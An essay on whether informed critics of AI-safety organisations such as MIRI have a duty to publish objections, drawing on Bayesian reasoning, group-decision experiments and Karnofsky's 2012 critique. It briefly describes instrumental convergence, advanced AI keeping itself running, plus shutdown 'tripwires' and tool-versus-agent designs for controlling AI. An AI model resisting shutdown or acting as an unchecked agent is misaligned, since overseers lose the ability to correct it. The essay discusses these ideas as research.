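# Whether Critics of AI-Safety Organisations Have a Duty to Publish Their Objections

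## The organisations, their critics and the question

An AI-safety organisation is one whose stated purpose is to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the argument about these organisations has concerned charities, which depend on donations from people who cannot easily check their work. Some people who could check it, because they have read the research or worked in the office, think that a particular organisation achieves little or does harm, but say so only to friends or not at all. Around 2010, a dispute about one small charity, the Singularity Institute, prompted the still-open question of whether such critics have a duty to publish their objections.

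The stakes come from the existential risks these charities try to prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). An existential risk is a risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early, or permanently loses most of what its future could have held. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, excludes even a conventional world war, since humanity could eventually recover.

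### The Singularity Institute and its neighbours

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its first aim was to speed up the arrival of AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to fear that machines much cleverer than humans would endanger people, and the charity began working to prevent that. In January 2013, after selling its yearly conference to Singularity University, it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to avoid being confused with the buyer (MIRI, 2013). Its work has changed more than once since then. The latest change came in about 2022, according to MIRI (2025), when technical research gave way to warning the public and governments about the race to build superintelligence.

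Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a forum on how to reason better, in 2009. According to the site's own *History of Less Wrong*, he wanted to teach the thinking skills that AI-safety research would need. Many of the institute's supporters, and several of its best-informed critics, therefore met on a site its founder had built. The forum faded in 2015 and 2016, and a new team revived it in 2017, as Bloom (2019) recounts in *A brief history of LessWrong*.

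Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. Some pay for malaria nets, while others have concluded that reducing existential risk outweighs every other cause because so many future lives depend on it.

GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, evaluates charities and publishes its reasoning so that donors can follow or dispute it. Most of its work is on health in poor countries. GiveWell (2026) reports that it raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year.

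Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. It makes grants rather than advising the public. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) ranks it as by far the biggest funder of AI safety.

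Critics of AI-safety organisations usually know the people they criticise and the people who fund them. Karnofsky assessed the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, which had given the charity more than $14.7 million by July 2022. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz gave a further $10 million in early 2026.

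### Why nobody can count the results

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that saving a life costs between $3,500 and $5,500, depending on the programme. The figures draw on studies of how many deaths a medicine or a mosquito net prevents, and on monitoring of whether people received it. They may be off, but they estimate something that has happened many times.

The effect of a charity that works on existential risk is the difference between the chance of catastrophe with its work and the chance without it. Nobody can observe either probability. Catastrophe might never come, whether or not the charity made a difference. If it does come, there may be nobody left to learn from it. Bostrom notes that the usual method of seeing what goes wrong and then fixing it fails when there is "no opportunity to learn from failure".

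MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. By GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life, that sum would save roughly 1,300 to 2,000 lives. Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, MIRI would match this by lowering the chance of extinction by about two in ten million. Counting the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's most cautious estimate, it would need to lower the chance by only one or two in ten trillion. No one could measure a change that small, or even tell whether the risk had gone down or up. An increase is a real possibility. The Singularity Institute began by trying to hasten the technology it later feared, and in a 2010 discussion of the institute on the GiveWell blog, a reader named Ian Turner asked what would follow if a charity in this line of work ended up bringing about the end of life.

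People have tried to do better than this. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, the film-maker Michaël Trazzi (2025) asked the EA Forum for public estimates of the form "$10 million to this group lowers extinction risk by so much". Michael Dickens replied that nothing as rigorous as GiveWell's work was possible. Rough models were possible, and Nuño Sempere had built some in 2021. But anyone building one would have to make up the uncertain inputs, readers would disagree about them, and different inputs would give wildly different answers. Dickens still thought people should build more of them. Earlier that year Lydia Nottingham had spent a week on the same problem, and wrote in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* that it was not feasible to evaluate all of the fifty-odd nonprofits in one go.

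So donors rely on signs of progress, and they disagree about which signs count. *Tumblr on MIRI*, a 2014 Slate Star Codex post, for example, reports the blogger Scott Alexander's long exchange with a critic who had a physics doctorate and worked in machine learning. The critic had counted six peer-reviewed papers and thirteen conference presentations in MIRI's whole existence and called this horribly unproductive for a research institute. Alexander answered that until about 2013 the charity had mainly worked to spread an idea, and that the idea had reached Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the people who wrote the standard AI textbook. Both had their facts roughly right, but they disagreed about the charity's purpose, which a count of papers could not settle.

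When donors can't assess an organisation by its results, much of the evidence they can get is the judgement of people who know it well, so it matters whether those people share their views.

### What critics object to, and who they are

Some objections concern the organisation's argument. In the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), for example, Karnofsky agreed that AI carried enormous risks but doubted that any project he had heard of for directly reducing existential risk would improve humanity's chances more than ordinary good works do. Anyone who reads the published case can test such an objection, and the organisation can answer it without releasing internal documents.

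Other objections concern how the organisation is run, such as that it hires badly, drifts between projects or gets little done for its money. The complaint about MIRI's six papers is of this kind. An outsider can see part of the evidence, but the rest is in budgets, abandoned plans and how staff spend their time, so the critic with the best grounds is often someone who owes the organisation discretion.

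A charge of misconduct alleges that somebody misled donors, misused money or mistreated staff. Such a charge explicitly or implicitly identifies people, and seriously wrongs them if it is false. Donors have a claim to hear a true charge, and that claim does not depend on any theory about AI.

The critics differ as much as the objections. People had asked GiveWell, an outside evaluator, several times for its view of the Singularity Institute before Karnofsky wrote that the institute did not look like a strong opportunity for donors. He published a much longer critique in 2012. An evaluator invites the public to rely on its verdicts, so readers may reasonably take its silence about a charity to mean something.

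A community member has made no such offer. Jonah S., who commented under the same post, had written "Existential Risk and Public Relations" and argued that donors need to be especially vigilant to make sure an organisation in this field is making a positive difference. Nobody had appointed or paid Jonah S. to make this criticism. Someone in that position gives up evenings to write and may then meet the people criticised at the next gathering.

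An employee usually knows more than either and has more to lose, because wages, references and sometimes a visa depend on the employer. The employee has often also promised to keep certain things confidential. The roles can overlap. Before defending MIRI, for example, Alexander disclosed having done some odd jobs for it years earlier.

An *informed critic* here means someone with a reasoned objection and enough knowledge for the objection to deserve weight. A person may know enough to make one objection but not another. The physicist in Alexander's exchange, for example, had read some of the institute's older technical documents and was unimpressed, but thought its newer results in logic looked right and admitted to being a poor judge of their subtleties.

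Critics who say nothing in public have often objected in private. *Open criticism* is an objection that donors, staff and other critics can read and answer. *Private criticism* goes to the organisation, its funders or trusted colleagues. It can work, because the organisation may fix the problem or a large funder may quietly decline to renew a grant. But small donors never see private criticism, and a second critic who holds the other half of the evidence can't combine it with the first critic's.

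Much of the serious criticism in this field is private, partly by design. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that GiveWell should keep publishing nearly all its reasoning, because it makes recommendations to the public, while Open Philanthropy would stop writing up every grant in detail. The general audience had sent Open Philanthropy few helpful criticisms, and most of its critical feedback came from the communities that knew the issues best. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving nine years later, and *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) conceded that its early, radical transparency "didn't scale well". In Trazzi's thread, Austin Chen, founder of the funding platform Manifund, described AI safety as a tight-knit field where impressions travel by word of mouth. Impressions shared this way mainly help people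 with contacts in the field.

### From one charity to an industry

Critics of AI-safety organisations had far fewer of them to examine in 2010 than in 2025. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a census posted on the EA Forum, lists only two technical organisations founded before 2010, the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By 2025 it lists about 70 technical organisations and nearly 50 that do policy, advocacy and similar work, with a few appearing on both lists. Estimated full-time staff rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. These figures are rough. The compiler gathered them from web searches and the organisations' own sites, and commenters quickly pointed out missing groups, especially Chinese ones.

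Funding for AI-safety organisations has grown. MIRI's budget was about $1 million in 2014, and it now spends seven times that. FAR.AI, a single research charity, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). An objection that might once have redirected a few hundred thousand dollars can now affect tens of millions.

The same census includes the safety staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that build the most advanced AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that safety is part of the reason they exist, so a critic can ask whether they reduce the danger or add to it, as Karnofsky asked of the Singularity Institute. The question is more serious for a company because, if it fails, it may have built the dangerous system itself, whereas a failed charity has wasted money and attention.

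Critics of a company are in a different position from critics of a charity. A charity needs its donors to believe in it, so an objection that persuades them reduces its budget immediately. A company's customers and investors may go on paying whatever they think of its safety work. Its employees commonly sign confidentiality agreements, and many hold shares that would lose value in a scandal. Some of what they know is a commercial secret, and publishing it could break the law or, worse from the critic's own point of view, help a rival build the same thing faster. But they may be able to take their objections to a regulator instead. A regulator with powers over AI companies can demand documents and keep a source's name out of the press, whereas charity regulators examine accounts and legal duties, not whether a research programme makes extinction less likely. The census also lists an AI Whistleblower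 Initiative and a one-person watchdog called AI Lab Watch, both founded in 2024.

Charities and AI companies are not always clearly separate, so a critic of a charity may also end up arguing against a company. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is becoming a major donor, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. One of FAR.AI's backers is a fund that the AI companies' industry body supports.

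### The question

Publishing an objection to an AI-safety organisation can do good even if staying silent is not wrong. Donors might choose better and the organisation might improve, and with existential risk at stake even a slight improvement could matter a great deal. But giving a kidney to a stranger also does a great deal of good, and few people think that everyone with two kidneys is at fault. A *duty to publish* here means a moral requirement, so that a critic who keeps quiet deserves blame. Anyone who asserts such a duty has to show more than that publication would help (unless morality always requires whatever helps most, which many people deny). The argument for the duty is that silence adds to the danger. If donors and staff take the absence of published objections as a sign that informed people have none, then quiet critics help to keep money and talent in the wrong place, and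 they bear some responsibility for the danger that results. This argument justifies blame only if silence does mislead people in this way and the mistake is large enough to matter.

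## How silence by informed critics could raise existential risk

The argument that informed critics' silence raises existential risk has several causal steps, any of which could fail.

1. An AI-safety organisation can waste scarce money and talent, or can make the danger from AI worse.
2. Some people know that a particular organisation is doing one of these things.
3. Most of its donors and staff do not know.
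4. If the people who know published their objections, donors and staff would find out and take their money and work elsewhere.
5. So existential risk is higher while the critics stay silent than it would be if they published.

The conclusion compares a world where the critics publish with one where they don't. It can therefore hold even for an organisation that does some good, provided the money would do more good elsewhere. Whether the critics are to blame for the difference is a separate, moral question.

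How much an AI-safety charity's waste reduces safety depends on what its donors would otherwise do with the money. If a donor would otherwise buy a car, the waste hasn't reduced safety at all. In 2010 this was a serious gap in the argument, because hardly any other group was working on the problem. A donor who leaves one organisation now has dozens of others to choose from, so waste probably reduces safety more than it did then. If an organisation makes the danger worse, taking money away from it would help even if none of that money went to other safety work.

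### How an organisation could make the danger worse

Jonah S., the GiveWell commenter who urged donors to be vigilant, described one way in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post signed "multifoliaterose". When an advocate makes a claim that listeners find incredible, they take both the claim and whatever else they associate with the advocate less seriously. If the advocate is known for warning about existential risk, listeners become less willing to think about it than if they had never heard the warning. Other people then avoid the subject for fear of looking like part of the same crowd. This can happen even when the claim is true, because listeners have no way to check it.

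Jonah S., a graduate student in mathematics, drew on personal experience of meeting many clever people who, in the student's view, ought to take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. In the post, Jonah S. singled out Yudkowsky's remark that he knew of nobody at present who could take over his project if a meteorite hit him. Jonah S. concluded that donations to the Singularity Institute were, on balance, increasing existential risk.

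Carl Shulman, another early member of the same community, disagreed. According to the post, he thought the institute had done some damage to the subject's reputation but that its overall effect was positive. Jonah S. answered that even if Shulman was right, donors should withhold their money and tell the institute they would give once its staff took more care over such claims. By that reasoning, a critic has to prove only that an organisation could easily do better, not that it does net harm. But one donor alone has little bargaining power, so the plan depends on telling other donors about it.

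Neither of them had counted the people the institute drew in or the people it drove away. Settling the matter would require comparing the two groups and estimating what each would otherwise have done. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides a small part of this evidence. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a short talk at Harvard on the danger of superintelligence, then took objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered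 theirs and none raised it.

These results only weakly favour Shulman. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The people Jonah S. worried about would have stayed at home, so the survey would have missed them. One of the two researchers gave the talk, and they measured opinions the same evening, when some people may have felt pressure to agree. By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies had also signed a public statement about extinction, so the warning sounded much less odd than it had in 2010.

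Other critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that people exposed to stories of existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The review leaves open whether funders and regulators respond the same way.

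So an organisation in this field could plausibly do harm, though nobody has shown that the Singularity Institute did. In February 2014 Jonah S. wrote in a note added to the top of the post that it had relied on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute, that the concerns were legitimate but had mattered less than the author thought, and that they no longer applied to MIRI.

### How much the critics know

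That note casts some doubt on the claim that some people *know* an organisation is failing. Jonah S. had followed the institute closely and corresponded with its president, Michael Vassar, before publishing. If a critic that careful could be partly wrong, unpublished objections are unlikely to be more reliable.

In 2010, Alexander Kruel, who donated to the institute, asked on LessWrong why the novelist Vernor Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were not using all their influence to warn people if Yudkowsky was right. He also asked why AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky did not signal their support. No third party had examined the institute's reasoning, yet people were giving it considerable sums. Kruel suggested that these informed outsiders had perhaps noticed something that the supporters had missed.

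Kruel decided to write to some of them. The first person to answer dismissed the institute as a cult and called Yudkowsky a high-school dropout who had never written a computer program. When Kruel posted the reply, a reader pointed to a program Yudkowsky had written, and Kruel added a warning that the correspondent might not have been honest or well informed. Another reader pointed out that an abusive summary can have good arguments behind it, but the correspondent had given no arguments, so nobody could tell whether this one did.

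This is only one letter, but it illustrates a general problem. Other people cannot test an objection while it stays private, so a critic can stay sure of it for years because of a mistake that a stranger would quickly spot. Many people may disapprove of an organisation while only a few are informed critics, and outsiders have difficulty telling the two groups apart. Some of the objections that critics withhold are wrong, which weakens the argument that silence does harm. The possibility of error also gives critics a reason to publish, because publishing would help them discover their mistakes.

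### What a donor can conclude from silence

Suppose, though, that the critics are right. Their silence misleads donors only if donors draw something from it, and Bayes' rule gives the amount they ought to draw. The rule starts from how likely the donor thought a flaw was beforehand. It then compares how often one would expect silence about a flawed organisation with how often one would expect it about a sound one:

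P(flawed | silence) = P(flawed) × P(silence | flawed) ÷ [P(flawed) × P(silence | flawed) + P(sound) × P(silence | sound)]

The numbers that follow are invented. A donor thinks there is a 30% chance that an organisation is seriously flawed. Sound organisations sometimes attract published objections too, so the chance of silence about a sound one is 90%. If critics of flawed organisations usually speak up, and only 20% of flawed organisations escape published criticism, then silence is good news:

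0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 9%

If critics rarely speak up, and 80% of flawed organisations escape, silence means very little:

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.24 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 28%

The same method gives the donor's estimate after someone publishes an objection, if the donor knows only that it exists.

| Share of flawed organisations that escape published criticism | Chance of a flaw after silence | Chance of a flaw after a published objection |
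|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 77% |
| 80% | 28% | 46% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

In the bottom row critics are as quiet about flawed organisations as about sound ones, and the donor learns nothing either way.

Donors can misjudge organisations if they are wrong about how often critics speak publicly. Suppose that 30 of 100 organisations are flawed, critics rarely speak, and 87 organisations have no published criticism. A donor who believes that critics usually speak will expect about eight of those 87 to be flawed, when in fact 24 are. Conversely, where critics do usually speak, a donor who suspects that they are too frightened to do so will put the chance that an uncriticised organisation is flawed at 28% instead of 9%, and may turn away from a sound one.

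The chance that a whole group stays silent depends heavily on how likely each member is to speak. If five people know about a flaw and decide independently whether to publish, and each has a 28% chance of speaking, all five will stay quiet about 19% of the time. If each has a 4% chance, all five will stay quiet about 82% of the time. A donor who overestimates each person's willingness to speak will therefore greatly overestimate how strongly their joint silence suggests that there is no flaw. In a field where the critics know each other, they won't decide independently, and the silence of five may be little more reassuring than the silence of one.

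All this assumes that donors take silence as a good sign, which Robin Hanson had doubts about. In *What Evidence in Silence or Confusion?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he recalled working on Xanadu, a forerunner of the web. His colleagues there supported several unpopular ideas, such as freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. They hoped that once people could look everything up, readers would notice that nobody had published a detailed case against the ideas and would warm to the ideas as a result. Hanson thought the effect was weaker than they had hoped.

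### When silence counts against the organisation

Hanson's post explains why people may read the same silence in opposite ways. Silence may be a sign of contempt, because officials and academics who think an idea is nonsense often consider it a waste of time to answer, or fear that answering would make it respectable. But experts do sometimes write long rebuttals of popular nonsense, such as creationism. They would be more likely to write one if they had a strong case against an idea, so the lack of any rebuttal counts a little in its favour.

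Kruel had taken the silence of famous outsiders as a possible sign of contempt. So had Karnofsky, who could direct much more money. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he described how he had thought about MIRI since first hearing of it in 2007. He could see the basic logic of its concern but felt unqualified to judge it. He thought the most important fact about MIRI was that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. He concluded that strong arguments against its work probably existed, though he did not know them, and that the experts were not bothering to make them.

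In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky guessed at what the missing argument was. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked in AI. Their colleagues, he gathered, mostly took no interest in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have any concrete reason to dismiss it. His biggest surprise was the response to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose message seemed to him very close to MIRI's. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or tear it apart. Instead the book won a good deal of praise, the published criticisms did not persuade him, and none of the researchers he read used the argument he had attributed to them. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. After a conference early in 2015, he concluded that his guess about strong hidden counterarguments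 had been false, and that the experts had been silent because no academic field was responsible for the problem.

Karnofsky assumed that experts would be much more likely to stay silent if MIRI was wrong than if it was right. But people who have never examined an organisation stay silent whether it is right or wrong, so their silence is not evidence either way. Yudkowsky had given this explanation years earlier, in an exchange with Hanson on LessWrong about why leading AI researchers did not share his conclusions. He replied that they had "no idea I exist".

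Some later evidence supports this. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety. One question was about instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. This is one of the basic ideas in AI safety, yet 63% had never heard of it or knew it only by name. The people least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and people who are already worried have more reason to read up on the subject, so the survey can't show that unfamiliarity makes people less worried. But the results do make it hard to treat a typical machine-learning researcher's silence as a considered judgment.

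Silence sometimes hides agreement. Someone who replied to Kruel cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought human-level AI by 2100 somewhat more likely than not and took the possible disasters seriously. Chalmers had not said so in public until the Singularity Institute invited him to speak at its yearly conference.

If MIRI's concern was justified, the misreading did a lot of harm. For about eight years Karnofsky, an influential adviser to donors, held back from a cause that he later called an outstanding opportunity, partly because of objections that nobody had made. Even poor objections would have helped him if they had been published, because he could have seen that they were poor. His case suggests that open criticism can bring money to organisations that donors wrongly distrust, as well as take it away from bad ones, which is the usual argument for it.

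### When each critic knows only part

In the cases so far, each critic has held a complete objection. In practice, a former employee may know that a project quietly collapsed, while a mathematician elsewhere has noticed that a key result is weak. The two facts are damning only in combination. Psychologists study this situation using "hidden profiles", group decisions where the best choice is clear from all the facts but no member starts with all of them.

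Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In 18 groups every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups each member saw only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. Together the four members still had every fact and only had to share them, but just 18% of these groups chose A.

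A flawed charity's position is closer to candidate B's. In 21 of the groups, every member had read all four of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. Discussion made their mistake worse, raising the share of these students who preferred B from 61% to 75%. They mainly brought up what they all already knew and what supported the candidate they already liked. Similarly, everyone can read about a charity's mission and successes on its website, while knowledge of its faults may be scattered among people who each know of one.

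The students had no reason to hide anything, and the researchers had warned them that others might have different information. So groups can fail to pool what they know even when nobody is afraid to speak. The result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups with scattered information were about eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups in which everyone had all of it. Paying people to get the right answer doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, and their groups still found the right one less often than they would have by guessing.

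These students had to hand back their descriptions before the discussion, work from memory and agree on a single choice, whereas donors can keep a written critique, reread it and each decide for themselves. Donors may also know each other, which seems to help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had small groups identify the culprit in a criminal case. When the members held different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better than groups of strangers. That is encouraging for donors who belong to a close-knit field, but someone who reads about a charity online and donates is more like one of the strangers.

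Publication would put every fact in front of all donors, roughly as the researchers did for the 18 fully informed groups. But 17% of those groups still chose wrongly, even though they had all the facts from the start. Later experiments suggest that when members have already formed a preference, almost half of groups would still miss the best choice after exchanging every fact, because members judge new facts by that preference. Someone who has given to a charity for ten years has a stronger preference than a student who has read about an imaginary candidate for a few minutes.

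### When donors follow each other

Donors also watch what other donors do. Economists call it an *information cascade* when people follow earlier choices and disregard their own evidence. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced cascades with two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark, the other two dark and one light. The experimenters secretly chose an urn. Each participant in turn looked privately at one ball from it, put it back and announced to the group which urn they thought it was. Correct guesses earned money.

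If the first two people guess the mainly light urn and the third draws a dark ball, the third still does best to guess "light". The earlier guesses suggest two light draws, which outweigh one dark draw and leave the odds at two to one in favour of the light urn. The fourth person hears three guesses for light, but the third guess adds no information, because that person would have guessed light whichever ball they drew. The fourth person and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the third. Twenty people may end up agreeing because of two matching balls, and such a pair points to the wrong urn one time in five. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made them rational.

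People follow others less readily than the theory suggests. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments of this kind and found that the average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, although anything above even odds should have been enough. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2013 and found the same tendency but a smaller one, according to FORRT's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, an entry in a register of replications. By contrast, *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) repeated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with the others, and found substantial cascades. A donor whose friends all support the same charity also gets some reward for agreeing.

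In one respect, real dissent is even less visible than dissent in the laboratory. Everyone in the urn game has to announce a guess, but later donors see only the gifts, so they can't tell a critic who decided not to donate from someone who has never heard of the charity. However, donors can read a charity's work and ask other donors for their reasons, which the urn players could not do. The experiments therefore don't settle how much donors to AI-safety groups copy each other.

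The experiments suggest that breaking the silence can have a large effect. A cascade of twenty people that rests on two light balls will collapse if somebody shows the group three dark ones. Something similar may have happened under Jonah S.'s post. A long-time reader reported that the institute's handling of a recent quarrel on the site had lowered their estimate of its chances, and a newcomer called the post's main point, if anything, an understatement. Another commenter remarked, "Once one person starts being critical, critics start coming out of the woodwork." The commenter meant this as praise for LessWrong, but it also implies that these people already had doubts that nobody reading the site could have known about.

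### From mistaken beliefs to higher risk

Donors and job applicants misled by critics' silence raise existential risk only if their money or work would otherwise have done more good. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of AI safety, hears a good deal of criticism in private, so public silence probably misleads it less than it misleads others. Silence misleads small donors and job applicants most. Small donors account for less of the money, which limits the damage. Misleading applicants may do more harm, because an able researcher could spend five years on a hopeless project, and someone outside the field has few people to ask before accepting the job.

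The size of the effect also depends on whether the missing objections are good. In the earlier example of a hundred organisations with quiet critics, thirteen attract a published objection. Six of these are flawed and seven are sound, so a donor who abandoned every criticised organisation would be wrong slightly more often than right. Suppose that people become four times as willing to publish, and that the extra objections are no more likely to target flawed organisations than the old ones were. Fifty-two organisations are then criticised, of which twenty-four are flawed and twenty-eight are sound. Criticism is no more informative than before, because 46% of the criticised organisations are flawed in both cases. But silence is much more informative, because only six of the forty-eight uncriticised organisations are flawed, or about 13%, compared with 28% before.

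This extra frankness lets a donor trust the uncriticised organisations more, but it also leads the donor to abandon the twenty-eight sound ones that somebody has attacked. If an attack makes a good organisation lose its funding, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit. Much depends on whether donors read the objections or only notice that they exist. Donors who read them can sometimes tell a good objection from a bad one, as Karnofsky did with the critics of *Superintelligence*, and can then leave the flawed organisations without abandoning the sound ones.

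## The Singularity Institute: what published criticism changed

Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute is the best-documented case of a published objection to an AI-safety organisation. He raised his doubts with the institute's staff before publishing them, and he explained why he was making them public. The institute answered at length, and four years later he wrote about what he had got wrong.

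### The interviews of 2011

In early 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme, and some other staff. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff had no immediate plans for more money, so Karnofsky wondered whether to tell existing donors that the charity was a "hold", which they should keep supporting, or a "sell".

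Karnofsky agreed with the institute that AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity and that AI with the right ones would do enormous good. He doubted that the institute's work would help to bring about the good outcome, but he gave his doubts little weight because he knew so little about AI research. So he looked for signs of rare ability at the institute, such as patents, publications or products that people would pay for. The staff said they were already trying to publish more, but they were wary of products because anything useful for building advanced AI might bring the danger closer. Karnofsky suggested harmless products, such as translation software, but they still disagreed.

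Murray and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, corrected the notes of the conversation, and Karnofsky posted them to a public GiveWell discussion group. He also debated the subject with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. According to the staff, Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none. In the transcript, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn hoped for inventions such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to misbehave, and Karnofsky described an AI that would work like Google Maps. Several of Karnofsky's main objections were therefore public a year before he made them famous.

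### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong in May 2012. GiveWell had recently begun to consider charities of every kind, but it did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. He made three main claims.

Karnofsky's most serious objection was that acting on the institute's ideas would make a catastrophe more likely. The institute expected someone to build an AI far more intelligent than humans. It thought such a machine would have a *utility function*, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and would do whatever raised the score. Since nobody could stop the machine, its designers had to get the rule right beforehand. The institute called a machine with a suitable rule "Friendly" and wanted to develop a theory of how to build one. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that it had succeeded, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent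 and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the machine on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also believed the institute had ignored a safer way to build AI. He thought its theory would most likely be irrelevant, but that if it affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk.

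He also claimed that the institute showed signs of being an ineffective organisation. It had published an enormous amount without clearly answering his basic objections. Few distinguished people endorsed its views, and it set itself few goals that it could visibly fail to meet. Its staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational, yet they had few of the achievements he would expect from such people. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of AI. In 2009 the institute had also lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget.

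Karnofsky's remaining objection was to a common argument from supporters that even a tiny chance of success made the institute a good investment, because the whole future was at stake. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. Someone who multiplies the size of the threat by any probability above zero will always end up paying. Karnofsky thought something must be wrong with reasoning that anyone can exploit so easily. The institute's leaders agreed. They had told him in 2011 that others made this argument on their behalf but that they did not, and Muehlhauser repeated in 2012 that they thought the chance of a large effect was not tiny.

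Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could give to charities later. The institute might then improve to win them back.

He hoped publishing would have one of three results. Someone might change his mind with a new argument, and he would then probably try to raise money for the institute. The institute might accept his objections and become a better organisation within a few years. Or it might fail to change and lose supporters, freeing their money for other work. He expected any of these to be good for the institute's mission, even if the last was bad for the institute. He hoped the merits of the arguments would decide the outcome, but he could not ensure this, and he left out a fourth possibility, that a mistaken critique would persuade donors and cause a good organisation to shrink.

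Karnofsky also wrote that a reply, or better achievements or endorsements, might change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute's director or most of its board had approved them, but warned that he might not read all the readers' comments. GiveWell did not publish charities' confidential information without their consent, and Karnofsky wrote that he had used only information the institute had already made public.

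### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's proposal for a safer way to build AI depends on a distinction between tools and agents. Both first use the data they have to work out which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, and lets the user decide what to do. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route, but the driver can reject it, change the settings or stay at home.

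Nearly all existing software worked as a tool or easily could, and Karnofsky saw no reason for a much more capable AI to be different. People could examine its plans, test them on a small scale and correct its goals before letting it act. They could even ask it how to make a safe agent, which might make the institute's theory unnecessary. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing about this possibility.

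He anticipated three replies. The first was that advanced AI would come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that such a program was bound to become an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop, leaving a better tool. The second was that a tool would have to collect data before comparing its options, and that collecting data is itself an action that might be dangerous. He answered that a tool could work with the data it already had and show its users how and why to collect more if that would help. The third was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was to stop such people rather than develop the theory.

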